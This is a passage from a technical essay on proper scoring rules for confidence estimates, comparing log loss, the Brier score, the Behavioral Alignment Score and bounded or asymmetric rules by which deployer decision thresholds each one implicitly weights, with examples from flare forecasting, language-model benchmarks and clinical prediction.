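Suppose the true probability is 1% and the model states 0.01%. Log loss adds 0.036 for this error, slightly more than the 0.035 it adds for stating 63% when the truth is 50%. The Brier score penalizes the second error about 170 times as much as the first. The first error misleads only deployers with thresholds between 0.01% and 1%, who are willing to use an answer that is almost certainly wrong. Whether log loss penalizes this error too heavily depends on whether such deployers exist, or their counterparts at the other end, who accept an answer at 99.99% but not at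 99%.

Selten also required a symmetry called neutrality: the penalty for stating p when the truth is q should equal the penalty for stating q when the truth is p. Log loss fails this test, since stating 0.99 when the truth is 0.95 adds 0.041 to the expected loss, while stating 0.95 when the truth is 0.99 adds 0.025. Selten proved that only the quadratic rule, of which the Brier score is a rescaled form, passes. For right-or-wrong answers, this follows from the threshold weights. Both errors mislead the deployers whose thresholds lie between the two probabilities. Each of them loses the distance from their threshold to 0.95 in the first case, and to 0.99 in the second. The weighted totals are equal for every pair of probabilities only if the weight is constant. Neutrality therefore requires equal weight at every threshold, so a developer with a reason to favour the clinic has the same reason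 to reject neutrality.

Bickel (2007) argues for log loss in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*. With more than two possible outcomes, it is the only proper rule that depends solely on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. Under the quadratic and spherical rules, a student can put more probability on the correct answer to a multiple-choice question than a classmate and still get a worse score. Bickel examined five years of exams at Stanford, in which 1,030 students assigned probabilities to four possible answers. On one question, switching from the logarithmic rule to the quadratic one would have moved a tenth of the students down the ranking by at least 21% of the class. Over a whole 15-question exam, though, the rankings under the two rules had a correlation of 0.991.

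That argument doesn't hold when the only question is whether one answer is right. The probability of "right" then determines the probability of "wrong", and Bickel notes that with two outcomes all three rules rank forecasters identically on a single question. Their rankings can still differ when scores are averaged over many questions. Merkle and Steyvers compared ten people who had forecast the same 21 world events, each with two possible outcomes. The rankings under log loss and the Brier score had a correlation of 0.15. One forecaster came third on the Brier score but last on log loss because a few extreme forecasts turned out wrong. The sample is small, but it shows how much the two rules can differ when some forecasters make extreme forecasts.

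Bickel also found that log loss usually distorts reports the least when forecasters are averse to risk and shade their stated probabilities to avoid a bad score. This matters much less for a model trained to minimise average loss than for people paid by score, because that objective is risk-neutral.

Another argument for log loss is that it measures statistical evidence. If one model's total log loss over a set of answers is 5 lower than another's, the observed pattern of right and wrong answers was e⁵, or about 148, times as probable under the first model's stated confidences as under the second's (multiplying the probabilities across answers). No other rule measures the evidence for one model over another in this way. But this evidence doesn't measure the benefit to a deployer. Roulston (2002), writing about forecasts as information, notes that a user's benefit has to be worked out from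 that user's own decisions and costs.

The most direct reply to Selten is that the error is disastrous for some people. Flores and colleagues see the extra weight on extreme cost ratios as desirable when one kind of mistake is far worse than the other. Merkle and Steyvers mention a gambler who wants to maximise the logarithm of wealth. Such a gambler divides all their money among the outcomes in proportion to their probabilities, so their wealth afterwards is proportional to the probability they gave the actual outcome. If that probability was zero, they lose everything and have nothing left to bet. The infinite loss is accurate for this gambler, but not for a brainstormer who misses one good idea.

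### One forecast, two verdicts

Log loss and the Brier score ranked two solar-flare forecasts in opposite orders. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared daily probabilities of a flare of class C1.0 or stronger on 577 days in 2016 and 2017, 30.3% of which had one. ASSA, a forecast from the Korean Space Weather Agency, had an average Brier score of 0.184, better than the 0.193 of MCSTAT, a forecast from Trinity College Dublin. But MCSTAT had an average log loss of 0.587, while ASSA's was infinite because on at least one day it gave zero probability to the outcome that occurred.

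Forecasting 30.3% every day would have given a Brier score of 0.211 and a log loss of 0.614, so MCSTAT's log loss was only slightly better than that of a forecast with no daily information. ASSA's probabilities were well calibrated overall, and its infinite log loss came from a fault that is easy to repair. The score breakdown from Dimitriadis and colleagues implies that recalibrating on the same data would cut ASSA's log loss to 0.529 and MCSTAT's to 0.486. Without recalibration, MCSTAT served users with low thresholds better, while ASSA was better for those with high thresholds.

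Forecasts of flares of class M1.0 or stronger, ten times the minimum intensity, support Selten better. These flares occurred on about 15 of 431 days (3.5%). A forecast called NICT, which only ever stated 0 or 1, had by far the best Brier score of the 17 compared, but its log loss was infinite. It also did better than the three others plotted beside it at most thresholds. With so few flare days, NICT's lead may be partly luck. Even so, anyone choosing by log loss would have ruled it out for its failures at the extremes, although it served most thresholds well.

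### What clipping does

A simple way to avoid infinite scores is to clip the confidence before scoring it, so that anything above 99% counts as 99% and anything below 1% counts as 1%. A wrong answer at full confidence then scores −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. One such error in the 577 days would have added only 0.008 to ASSA's average.

Clipping also changes which deployers affect the loss. Once every report above 99% gets the same score, deployers with thresholds above 0.99 no longer matter. Flores and colleagues prove that scoring clipped probabilities leaves the weight unchanged between the two limits and removes it everywhere else, once you subtract the small loss that a perfect forecast would still incur. The total weight of log loss is then finite, and the shares in the table above are exact for log loss clipped at 1% and 99%.

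Choosing the clipping limit therefore requires as much thought as choosing the scoring rule. A programmer who clips log loss at one in a million only to avoid infinite values leaves 42% of the weight on thresholds above 0.9. Clipping at 1% leaves 26% there, and clipping at 10% leaves none, so the clinic gets no weight.

The clipped rule is proper but no longer strictly proper, since 99.2% and 100% now get the same score. It still penalizes a model that states 99.9% for answers with a true probability of 80%, but a small reduction in the model's confidence would not lower the loss. Gradient-based training would therefore get no signal from those answers to correct the overconfidence. The developer can avoid this by training on the unclipped rule and clipping only for evaluation, but then the thresholds beyond the limits count in training again.

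## Does the weight count deployers or what they have at stake?

The elementary threshold score leaves out the size of a deployer's stakes, because it divides both costs by their sum, A+B. Adding up real losses across deployers means multiplying by that sum again, so the threshold weight is a product:

w(c) = (number of decisions made at threshold c) × (average A+B for those decisions).

If thresholds vary continuously, the first factor is a density instead of a count. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, derives this product for classifiers in general, and Levinstein does so for one person who doesn't yet know which decisions they will face.

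Suppose brainstormers make 10,000 decisions with a model. Using a bad idea loses them 0.2 minutes and missing a good one loses them 1.8, so A+B is 2. The clinic makes 1,000 decisions and loses 19 minutes and 1 minute for the same two errors, so A+B is 20. Multiplying the number of decisions by A+B gives each group a total weight of 20,000. The clinic's total would be the same if it made 100 decisions with ten times as much at stake in each. Log loss gives the clinic about five times the analyst's weight, which could reflect either five times as many clinics as analysts or equal numbers of both, with five times as much at stake for the clinics.

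Hand points out that if stakes are unrelated to thresholds, the second factor is constant and the weight only counts decisions. This condition is hard to meet. If a right answer saves the analyst and the clinic one minute each, the clinic's higher threshold can only come from a mistake that loses it more time, and its A+B is 20 against the analyst's 2.

### Two crowds with uniform thresholds

If decisions are spread evenly over all thresholds from 0 to 1, we know how many fall at each threshold but not what is at stake in them. Two reasonable choices of stakes lead to different scoring rules. Both rules use rewards, so higher is better.

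In one version, which Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, use for training, all payoffs stay between −1 and 1. Using a right answer earns 1, using a wrong one earns −1, and leaving the answer earns 2c−1 either way. Then A = 2c, B = 2(1−c) and A+B = 2 at every threshold. Deployers with thresholds below p use the answer and the rest leave it, so the average rewards are

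right: ∫ 1 dc from 0 to p, plus ∫ (2c−1) dc from p to 1, which equals 1 − (1−p)²,

wrong: ∫ (−1) dc from 0 to p, plus ∫ (2c−1) dc from p to 1, which equals −p².

This is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score.

In the other version, using a right answer always earns 1, leaving an answer earns 0, and using a wrong answer costs c/(1−c). (The measure of prediction models that medical researchers call net benefit uses the same scaling.) Only deployers who use the answer contribute to the average, which is

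right: ∫ 1 dc from 0 to p, which equals p,

wrong: −∫ c/(1−c) dc from 0 to p, which equals p + ln(1−p).

Here A = c/(1−c) and B = 1, so A+B = 1/(1−c). When thresholds are evenly spread, this sum is also the threshold weight. It is 1.1 for the brainstormer, 2 for the analyst and 20 for the clinic.

Bets make the difference concrete. Levinstein's example for the Brier score is a ticket that pays $2 if a claim is true, at a price drawn evenly between $0 and $2. The amount that changes hands is limited to $2 whatever the price. In the other version, the bettor always stands to win $1 and the amount at risk varies. At a threshold of 0.5 the bettor risks $1 to win $1, and at 0.95 the bettor risks $19. A third possibility is to fix the amount at risk at $1 and let the winnings vary. The shares in this table are for thresholds between 0.01 and 0.99:

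| Same for every deployer | A | B | Weight | Share at 0.9 and above | Share at 0.1 and below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A+B | 2c | 2(1−c) | 2 | 9% | 9% |
| Value of a right answer | c/(1−c) | 1 | 1/(1−c) | 50% | 2% |
| Harm of a wrong answer | 1 | (1−c)/c | 1/c | 2% | 50% |

The last row is the repaired version of absolute error. The last two weights add up to 1/(1−c) + 1/c = 1/(c(1−c)), which is the weight of log loss. Log loss therefore represents two uniform groups of deployers, one whose members agree on the value of a right answer and one whose members agree on the harm of a wrong answer.

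Which version fits depends on why deployers' thresholds differ. In the version with bounded payoffs, all deployers gain the same amount from using a right answer and lose the same amount from using a wrong one, and only the value of their fallback varies. A clinic with a threshold of 0.95 gets a payoff of 0.9 if it doesn't use the answer, perhaps because its staff will nearly always get it right themselves, so it loses only 0.1 by not using a right answer. In the version where a right answer is worth 1 to everyone, deployers have equally good fallbacks and differ in how much damage a mistake does. A clinic with excellent staff and a clinic with vulnerable patients can both have a threshold of 0.95, but on these scales the second has about ten times as much at stake.

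### Uniform on which scale?

The first factor is no more neutral than the second, because a developer can spread decisions evenly over thresholds, over log-odds or over the odds c/(1−c) themselves. Spreading decisions evenly over the odds puts as many between odds of 9 and 10 (thresholds of 0.900 and 0.909) as between odds of 0 and 1, which covers every threshold up to one half. Combining each choice with two of the scalings above gives the following shares of the weight at thresholds of 0.9 and above, again between 0.01 and 0.99:

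| Decisions spread evenly over | A+B the same for everyone | Right answer worth the same to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| thresholds | 9% | 50% |
| log-odds | 26% | 85% |
| odds | 91% | 99% |

Every figure in the table comes from a "uniform" assumption.

Hand has a different objection to spreading decisions evenly over thresholds. Doing so treats extreme cost ratios as being as likely as moderate ones, and Hand thinks few real problems are like that. Hand proposes a default weight proportional to c(1−c), which shrinks towards both ends. It is the reciprocal of log loss's weight and puts 3% of the total on thresholds of 0.9 and above. Hand concedes that the exact shape is arbitrary and recommends it mainly so that researchers can compare results. Hand advises anyone who knows more about the costs to use that knowledge and report the default as well.

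### The Behavioral Alignment Score

*BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) proposes grading language models with the Behavioral Alignment Score, which gives a reward of p for a right answer and p + ln(1−p) for a wrong one. Using none of the answers earns 0, so a negative score means that these deployers, taken together, would have done better to ignore the model.

Twelve models answered questions from three tests and gave a confidence with each answer. Every model scored below zero on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, with scores from −3.86 for GPT-4o mini to −0.48 for DeepSeek-R1. Scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.76 on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, and from −6.52 to 0.57 on problems from the AIME mathematics competition.

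The score can differ widely between models that do about equally well on the usual measures. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had nearly the same accuracy (19.4% and 20.2%) and calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy (68.1% and 68.8%). They also ranked their answers by confidence about equally well. Their error rates, averaged as answers are added from most to least confident, were 0.75 and 0.74. Yet Llama 3.3 scored −2.97 and Mistral Medium −1.26. Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to wrong answers that Llama 3.3 gave with near-certainty.

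Confident wrong answers matter so much because of what a few deployers have at stake. Wu and colleagues cap confidence at 99.99%, so a wrong answer at that confidence scores −8.21. The 5% of deployers with thresholds above 0.95 bear 75% of that loss, and the 1% with thresholds above 0.99 bear more than half of it. Under the Brier score, which assumes the same spread of thresholds, the 5% with the highest thresholds would bear about 10% of the loss. Raising the cap to 99.9999% would lower Wu and colleagues' worst score to −12.8.

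Recalibrating Llama 3.3's confidence on separate questions raised its score to 0.02. A model with the same accuracy would score about the same by stating 19.4% every time, so recalibration removed the harm but left the confidence of little use for telling right answers from wrong ones.

The models in this benchmark, which also include GPT-4o and Grok-3, are now old. King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) applied the score to newer systems in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*. They had agents built on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3 attempt long tasks, then asked other models how likely each attempt was to have succeeded. GPT-5.6 Sol's direct estimates scored −0.04 on software problems, −2.48 on business workflows and −2.17 on tasks that call for specialised skills. The best method, which splits success into smaller claims and multiplies the confidences in them, scored 0.37, 0.08 and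 0.14. But giving every attempt the overall success rate for its type of task (73.3%, 39.2% and 48.9%) would have scored about 0.38, 0.09 and 0.15. King and colleagues designed their method for cases where there are no past results from which to compute such a rate. Even so, a positive score alone doesn't show that the confidence helps anyone decide which attempts to accept.

### Is the score different in kind?

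Wu and colleagues compare their score with accuracy, calibration error, the Brier score, log loss and a ranking measure, and say that only theirs is derived from decision theory. But the mixture theorem shows that the Brier score and log loss can be derived that way too, since both add up losses from the same choice of whether to use an answer. Murphy derived the Brier score from such choices in 1966. The new score is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score and log loss, but it differs from them in assuming that a right answer is worth the same to everyone.

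The new score differs from log loss mainly at the bottom of the scale, which qualifies the related claim that log loss treats overconfidence and underconfidence symmetrically while the new score puts overconfidence first. Near the top, the two rules penalize errors almost identically. If the true probability is 95%, stating 99% adds 0.041 to the expected loss under log loss and 0.040 under the new score, and stating 91% adds 0.011 under either. If the true probability is 5%, stating 1% adds 0.041 under log loss but only 0.0008 under the new score. Log loss is symmetric between the two ends of the scale, and the new score removes that symmetry by giving very little weight to deployers like the brainstormer.

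This also fits a pattern in the benchmark, where the two scores were highly correlated across models and tests. Most of the models' serious errors were confident wrong answers, which the two rules penalize almost alike. Wu and colleagues construct an example where the rules differ. One model assigns 99.9% confidence to both a right answer and a wrong one, and another assigns 0.1% to both. Both models have a log loss of 3.45, but the new score gives the first −2.45 and the second almost exactly zero. Almost no deployer would use either of the second model's answers, but a deployer who misses a right answer never loses more than 1 on this scale.

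Wu and colleagues also let evaluators replace the even spread of thresholds with another. Their "safety-critical" version makes the number of decisions at each threshold c proportional to c², which lowers GPT-4o's score on the AIME problems from −5.06 to −13.61. This weighting function describes only how many decisions fall at each threshold. The stakes still grow with c as before, so the full threshold weight is 3c²/(1−c). An evaluator who chose the c² spread because mistakes are more serious at high thresholds would count that reason twice.

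### What "implicitly serves" can mean

In the weakest sense, saying that a training objective serves the clinic only describes the incentives it creates. The formula determines how much an error that crosses a threshold of 0.95 raises the loss, and therefore how strongly training pushes against that error. This is true whether or not any clinic exists and whatever the developer intended.

On a stronger reading, the weight is an assumption about users, which can be false. Checking it would require finding out how many decisions people make at each threshold and how much they lose from a mistake. Hand insists that this information has to come from the problem, not the model, and criticizes the area under the ROC curve, a popular measure of ranking, for taking it from the model. The threshold weights implied by that measure depend on the model's own scores, so using it to compare two models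 amounts to grading each for a different set of users. A fixed scoring rule avoids that fault, but its assumption about users can still be wrong.

Levinstein's account of inaccuracy as expected practical loss is the clearest version of this reading, because it makes the right scoring rule depend on the person and the question. A homeowner should care whether the chance of a house fire is 1% or 0.01%, because that affects how much insurance is worth buying. The difference between one in a million and one in ten million won't change anything the homeowner does. Log loss suits the first comparison but gives too much weight to the second. Using a single rule for every question is already a simplification, since people bet on the weather far more often than on whether the Sahara has an odd number of grains of sand.

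The choice of scoring rule can also change which evidence is more useful. In another of Levinstein's examples, a fan gives her team a 50% chance of having won. She can learn who pitched, which will move her estimate to 75% or 25%, or consult a source that has a 20% chance of revealing the result and is otherwise uninformative. Her expected Brier score is better if she learns who pitched (0.188 against 0.200), but her expected log loss is better if she consults the other source (0.55 against 0.56). Learning who pitched is more useful to someone with the analyst's threshold, while the other source is more useful to someone with the clinic's.

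Many philosophers reject this starting point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* sets out arguments that rest on purely epistemic utility and leave aside the practical results of acting on beliefs. Konek's *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* separates accuracy from "guidance value", which is how well a belief guides action. Proper scoring rules measure both, though the rule for one may differ from the rule for the other. *Epistemic Decision Theory's Reckoning* questions the more basic assumption that epistemic value can be expressed in numbers.

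If these critics are right, a developer could choose the Brier score as a measure of closeness to the truth without assuming anything about deployers. The description of incentives would still hold, because the penalty for errors at each threshold doesn't depend on why the developer chose the formula. But the developer could no longer say that the weights represent anybody's needs. To defend a confidence score to the people who will act on it, a developer needs Levinstein's kind of argument or some other evidence about their decisions.

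Levinstein's argument is about one person, and extending it to many people requires a value judgement. Levinstein assumes that the person has a single utility function, fixed except for its zero point and unit. The unit doesn't matter within one life, because changing it rescales every decision alike, but it does matter when comparing people. Multiplying all of the clinic's utilities by ten makes its weight ten times as large without changing its threshold or choices. c can be inferred from a deployer's choices to use or leave answers, but A+B on a scale shared with other deployers has to come from another source.

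Inside one organisation, staff time or money may work as a common unit for what is at stake. Across unrelated deployers, measuring stakes in money gives more weight to those who can pay more to avoid a mistake. Counting each deployer's worse mistake as 1 removes that advantage, and with evenly spread thresholds it leaves 7% of the weight at thresholds of 0.9 and above. Flores and colleagues suggest a common unit for one medical case. They find it natural to count death from prostate cancer as equally bad for every patient, while patients may differ in how much they mind the side effects of treatment. If treatment prevents the death, A+B equals the loss from dying, so it is the same for everyone. The weight then counts patients, and someone who dreads the side effects gets the same weight as someone who hardly minds them.

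## Whom do asymmetric and restricted scoring rules favour?

A developer whose deployers mostly resemble the clinic can use a scoring rule other than the Brier score or log loss, with more of its weight on high thresholds. The rule will still be proper, because any non-negative weighting of thresholds gives a proper rule.

The Brier score and log loss are both symmetric: 70% confidence in a right answer gets the same loss as 30% confidence in a wrong one, and in general S(p,1) = S(1−p,0). Replacing c by 1−c in the integral for S(p,1) gives

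S(p,1) = ∫ c·w(1−c) dc, from c = 0 to 1−p.

S(1−p,0) is the same integral with w(c) in place of w(1−c), so the two losses agree for every p exactly when w(c) = w(1−c). A symmetric rule therefore gives the clinic, with its threshold of 0.95, the same weight as a deployer with a threshold of 0.05, for whom missing a right answer is 19 times as bad as using a wrong one. An asymmetric rule favours one of them over the other, but reporting true confidence still minimises expected loss under both kinds of rule.

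### The Beta family

Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, put most of the common rules into one family with two adjustable numbers:

w(c) = c^(a−1) · (1−c)^(b−1).

The name comes from the Beta distribution in statistics, which has the same formula. The numbers a and b, which are different from the costs A and B, must both be greater than −1, or the losses have no lower limit.

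| a | b | Weight proportional to | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| −½ | −½ | 1/(c(1−c))^(3/2) | boosting loss |
| 0 | 0 | 1/(c(1−c)) | log loss |
| 0 | 1 | 1/c | repaired absolute error |
| 1 | 0 | 1/(1−c) | Behavioral Alignment Score |
| 1 | 1 | constant | Brier score |
| 2 | 2 | c(1−c) | rule with the H-measure's default weight |

The default weight of the H-measure, Hand's replacement for the area under the ROC curve, favours the analyst, putting 30% of the total on thresholds from 0.4 to 0.6, compared with 20% under the Brier score. Hand lets each deployer use whichever cutoff works best on the data, so the H-measure ignores miscalibration. The proper scoring rule with the same weight does penalize miscalibration, and its loss for a wrong answer at confidence p is p³/3 − p⁴/4.

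When a and b are both positive, the average threshold under the weight is a/(a+b), and a larger a+b concentrates the weight around that average. Buja and colleagues call this tailoring the rule to a threshold. For example, with a = 19 and b = 1, the average is 0.95, the clinic's threshold, and 86% of the weight is on thresholds above 0.9.

A milder case is easier to work through. Take a = 3 and b = 1, and multiply by 6 so that the total weight is 2, as for the Brier score. Then w(c) = 6c², and the integrals give

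S(p,0) = ∫ 6c³ dc, from c = 0 to p, which equals 1.5p⁴,

S(p,1) = ∫ 6c²(1−c) dc, from c = p to 1, which equals 0.5 − 2p³ + 1.5p⁴.

The clinic's weight is 5.4, the analyst's 1.5 and the brainstormer's 0.06. A wrong answer at full confidence gets a loss of 1.5 and a right answer at zero confidence gets 0.5. The ratio of those two extremes is always a/b when both are positive. For errors of ten percentage points, the expected loss rises by these amounts:

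| True probability | Stated | Brier score | Log loss | Weight 6c² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.010 | 0.044 | 0.0226 |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.010 | 0.026 | 0.0162 |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.010 | 0.026 | 0.0022 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.044 | 0.0006 |

At a true 80%, log loss penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence, by an even larger factor than the skewed rule does. At a true 20%, log loss penalizes underconfidence more. The skewed rule penalizes overconfidence more at both probabilities because its weight rises steadily from 0 to 1. But that weighting also means errors at low probabilities hardly count, so the rule protects the clinic at the brainstormer's expense.

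Skewing the weights can change a conclusion about real forecasters. Merkle and Steyvers compared 624 people who had forecast world events with the average forecast for the same events. Under the Brier score, the average beat 519 of them (83%), which is the familiar "wisdom of crowds" result. Under the Beta rule with a = 0.4 and b = 3.45, whose average threshold is about 0.10, it beat only 333 (53%). The forecasts were probabilities of change, such as a leader losing power, and the average forecast did well when nothing changed but badly when something did. Someone who prepares for any change with a 10% chance would therefore have gained little from using the average forecast.

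Merkle and Steyvers suggest first choosing the weight's average, a/(a+b), based on how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other. In their data, when that average was between 0.2 and 0.8, the results depended little on how tightly the weight clustered around it. The clustering mattered at more extreme averages, and it is harder to get from an expert than the average is. *Weighted Brier Score* (Zhu, Zheng and Chan, 2024) uses skewed Beta weights for medical risk models and sets the peak of the weight from expert opinion. Flores and colleagues object that experts can't easily say how spread out the weight should be, and that the peak moves if thresholds are measured in log-odds. With a = 2 and b = 8, the same rule has its peak at 12.5% on the ordinary scale and at 20% on the log-odds scale.

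### Rules built around a baseline

Robert Winkler's asymmetric rules, from the 1990s, score forecasts against a baseline probability r, such as the share of answers a model usually gets right. In the version based on squared error, the reward for stating a probability p is the squared error of r minus the squared error of p, divided by (1−r)² if p is above r and by r² if it is below. Stating the baseline earns zero, and a perfect forecast, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, earns a reward of 1.

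The two divisors make the rule asymmetric. The threshold weight is 2/(1−r)² above the baseline and 2/r² below it. For a model that is right 80% of the time (r = 0.8), the clinic gets a weight of 50, and the analyst and the brainstormer get about 3 each. In general, the share of the total weight above the baseline equals r.

This makes sense as a measure of skill, since it scales each departure from the baseline by the most anyone could gain in that direction. It describes deployers less well. If the same model is given harder questions and gets 30% of them right, the brainstormer's weight rises to 22 and the clinic's falls to 4, even though the clinic still needs 95% confidence and has the same patients and staff.

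A baseline can also work in the opposite direction. Merkle and Steyvers describe a later family by Jose, Nau and Winkler with a baseline r and a second number γ, greater than 1. Differentiating its expected score twice gives the weight

w(c) = c^(γ−2)/r^(γ−1) + (1−c)^(γ−2)/(1−r)^(γ−1).

At γ = 2 this is constant, so the baseline has no effect and the rule ranks models as the Brier score does. As γ approaches 1, the rule approaches log loss, whatever the baseline. At γ = 3 and r = 0.8, the brainstormer gets about eight times the clinic's weight, whereas Winkler's rule with the same baseline gives the clinic 16 times the brainstormer's weight. A developer who picks such a rule should compute the weights before assuming that a high baseline protects cautious deployers.

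### Why multiplying one loss is different

A more common way to discourage confident errors is to multiply the loss on wrong answers by a constant k and leave the loss on right answers alone. The resulting rule isn't proper, because it gives each deployer k times as much weight when the answer is wrong as when it is right.

To find the best report, write out the expected loss, which is q·S(p,1) + k(1−q)·S(p,0). Dividing it by q + k(1−q) doesn't move the minimum, and the result is the ordinary expected loss for an answer whose true probability is

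q* = q/(q + k(1−q)).

If the original rule was strictly proper, the best report is therefore q*, whichever rule it was. The multiplication divides the odds of being right by k. With k = 19, the clinic's own cost ratio, the best reports are:

| True probability | Best report |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.80 | 0.17 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.84 |

The system reports a true 95% as 50%, so it would suit the clinic if the clinic used every answer reported above 50%. But if the clinic reads the number as a probability and applies its usual 95% threshold, it allows for the harm of wrong answers twice and uses only answers whose true probability exceeds 99.7%. At a true 99%, it leaves the answer unused and has an expected loss of 0.0495, compared with 0.0095 if it had used the answer. The brainstormer, still using anything reported above 10%, would ignore every idea with less than a 68% chance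 of being right.

Deployers who know k can undo the distortion by multiplying the reported odds by k, which recovers the true probability. The class-weighted loss is proper when treated as a score for this corrected probability. For log loss, the threshold weight is then k/(c(1−c)(c + k(1−c))), which for k = 19 gives the clinic about 28 times the analyst's weight, up from five. So a developer can get the intended emphasis from a class-weighted loss, but only if the output is corrected before anyone acts on it.

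### Net benefit and the case against the Brier score

Medical researchers often avoid averaging over thresholds altogether. In decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006, they plot a model's net benefit at each threshold and look only at the thresholds that a doctor might plausibly hold. In the terms used here, net benefit is

(share of answers right and used) − c/(1−c) × (share of answers wrong and used).

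Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, describe the factor c/(1−c) as an exchange rate that puts benefits and harms on the same scale. In their setting, a right answer corresponds to a patient who has the disease, and using the answer corresponds to treating the patient. At a threshold of 5%, 19 unnecessary treatments cancel the benefit of one necessary treatment.

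Flores and colleagues show how this relates to the elementary threshold score. Let π be the share of answers that are right and R(c) the model's average elementary threshold score. Every right answer is either used or missed, so the share right and used is π minus the share missed. Substituting that into the definition gives

net benefit = π − R(c)/(1−c).

At any one threshold, π and 1−c are the same for every model tested on the same cases, so net benefit and the elementary threshold score rank models identically. Their rankings can differ only when the scores are averaged across thresholds, because an even average of net benefit weights R(c) by 1/(1−c).

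*The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) argues that the Brier score can favour the wrong test. Its main example is a surgeon deciding whether to remove lymph nodes near a cancer. The cancer has spread to the nodes in 20% of patients. Missing it leads to a recurrence, while the extra surgery is fairly benign, so low thresholds for removing the nodes are appropriate. One test detects 95% of the cases with spread and clears 50% of the patients without it. The other detects 50% and clears 95%.

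| Strategy | Brier score (lower is better) | Net benefit at 5% (higher is better) | Net benefit at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive test (detects 95%) | 0.410 | 0.169 | 0.090 |
| Specific test (detects 50%) | 0.140 | 0.098 | 0.090 |
| Operate on everyone | 0.800 | 0.158 | 0.000 |
| Operate on no one | 0.200 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

At a 5% threshold, operating on everyone is better than using the test with the best Brier score, even though operating on everyone has the worst Brier score. Assel and colleagues found the same problem with risk models. A model that overstated everyone's risk had a worse Brier score than one that understated it (0.171 against 0.154) but a higher net benefit at the 5% threshold (0.158 against 0.148).

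They blame the Brier score's dependence on disease prevalence. Flores and colleagues instead interpret the problem as one of averaging over thresholds that no clinician would hold, and the arithmetic supports them. Per patient, the average elementary threshold score is 0.10 − 0.06c for the specific test and 0.01 + 0.39c for the sensitive one. These lines cross at c = 0.20, so the specific test is better for anyone with a threshold above 20%, and 80% of the Brier score's weight falls on those thresholds. Net benefit also depends on prevalence. The sensitive test has the higher net benefit only when the threshold is below the prevalence.

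Assel and colleagues accept the Brier score as a general measure of prediction quality and have used it when developing models, but they object to using it to choose between clinical tests. They did not examine versions that penalize the two mistakes differently, which they believed nobody had used in practice.

### Averaging over a plausible range

If the trouble comes from irrelevant thresholds, a developer can drop them and keep the average. Flores and colleagues propose choosing a lower limit l and an upper limit u, then spreading the weight evenly between them. The calculation uses the clipping described earlier. Let y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let p′ and y′ be p and y after moving anything outside the range to the nearest limit. The average elementary threshold score over the range is then

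[(y − p′)² − (y − y′)²] / (2(u − l)).

For the lymph-node tests and a range of 5% to 20%, the sensitive test scores 0.059 and the specific one scores 0.093, which is the order the surgeons need. Operating on everyone scores 0.100 because its value falls to zero towards the top of the range.

The log version spreads the weight evenly over log-odds. It replaces the two squared errors with log losses and the denominator with the width of the range in log-odds. (The printed theorems omit the 2 from the first formula and a minus sign from the second. The missing 2 is harmless for ranking, but the missing sign would put the worst model first.)

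Experts can often name a range of thresholds when they can't name a single threshold or a distribution. They only have to say which thresholds are too low to justify the treatment's harms, and which require more certainty than any patient would want. A narrow range also makes the choice between the Brier score and log loss matter much less. For example, log loss's weight varies by a factor of only 1.8 between 1.66% and 3%.

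Those limits come from breast-cancer prevention, where doctors offer some women the preventive drug tamoxifen once their estimated risk passes a threshold. Guidelines have set that threshold at 1.66%, 2% and 3%. Flores and colleagues compared two logistic regression models with two versions of XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. One XGBoost version used a decision threshold of 2% during training.

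| Model | Brier score | Log loss | Bounded Brier score | Bounded log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, without breast density | 0.0263 | 0.156 | 0.000662 | 0.0153 |
| Logistic regression, with breast density | 0.0263 | 0.156 | 0.000662 | 0.0153 |
| XGBoost | 0.0263 | 0.155 | 0.000662 | 0.0153 |
| XGBoost, 2% threshold | 0.0415 | 0.193 | 0.000545 | 0.0123 |

The modified model ranks last of the four on both ordinary scores but first on both bounded ones. This is possible because the range from 1.66% to 3% has only 1.3% of the Brier score's weight. Flores and colleagues report that the ranking stays the same when the limits change moderately.

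The result may be starker than they present it. The bounded scores in their table appear to be totals over the range, not averages. If so, giving tamoxifen to every woman would score no more than 0.00062 on the bounded Brier score and 0.0137 on the bounded log score. The three ordinary models would then be worse for these decisions than having no model, and neither of the ordinary scores shows this.

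Few researchers report anything that would reveal such a reversal. Besides the reliance on accuracy noted earlier, the survey of 2,610 papers by Flores and colleagues found that 78.8% of the relevant papers at CHIL, a health conference, reported the area under the ROC curve, which miscalibration doesn't affect if it preserves the ranking. A second language model checked the counts, and Flores and colleagues looked over a handful of papers themselves. The survey counted the measures that papers reported, not how often a better-suited score would have led to a different choice of model.

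### The price of restriction

A bounded score rewards honest confidence only inside its range. Suppose a developer trains a model only for clinics, with a range of 90% to 99%. If an answer has an 80% chance of being correct, the model gets the same expected loss whether it states 0%, 10%, 80% or 90%, because the score clips them all to 90%. The clinic correctly leaves the answer unused whichever of these it sees. But an analyst who sees 0% will also leave it unused, with an expected loss of 0.40 instead of the 0.10 from using it.

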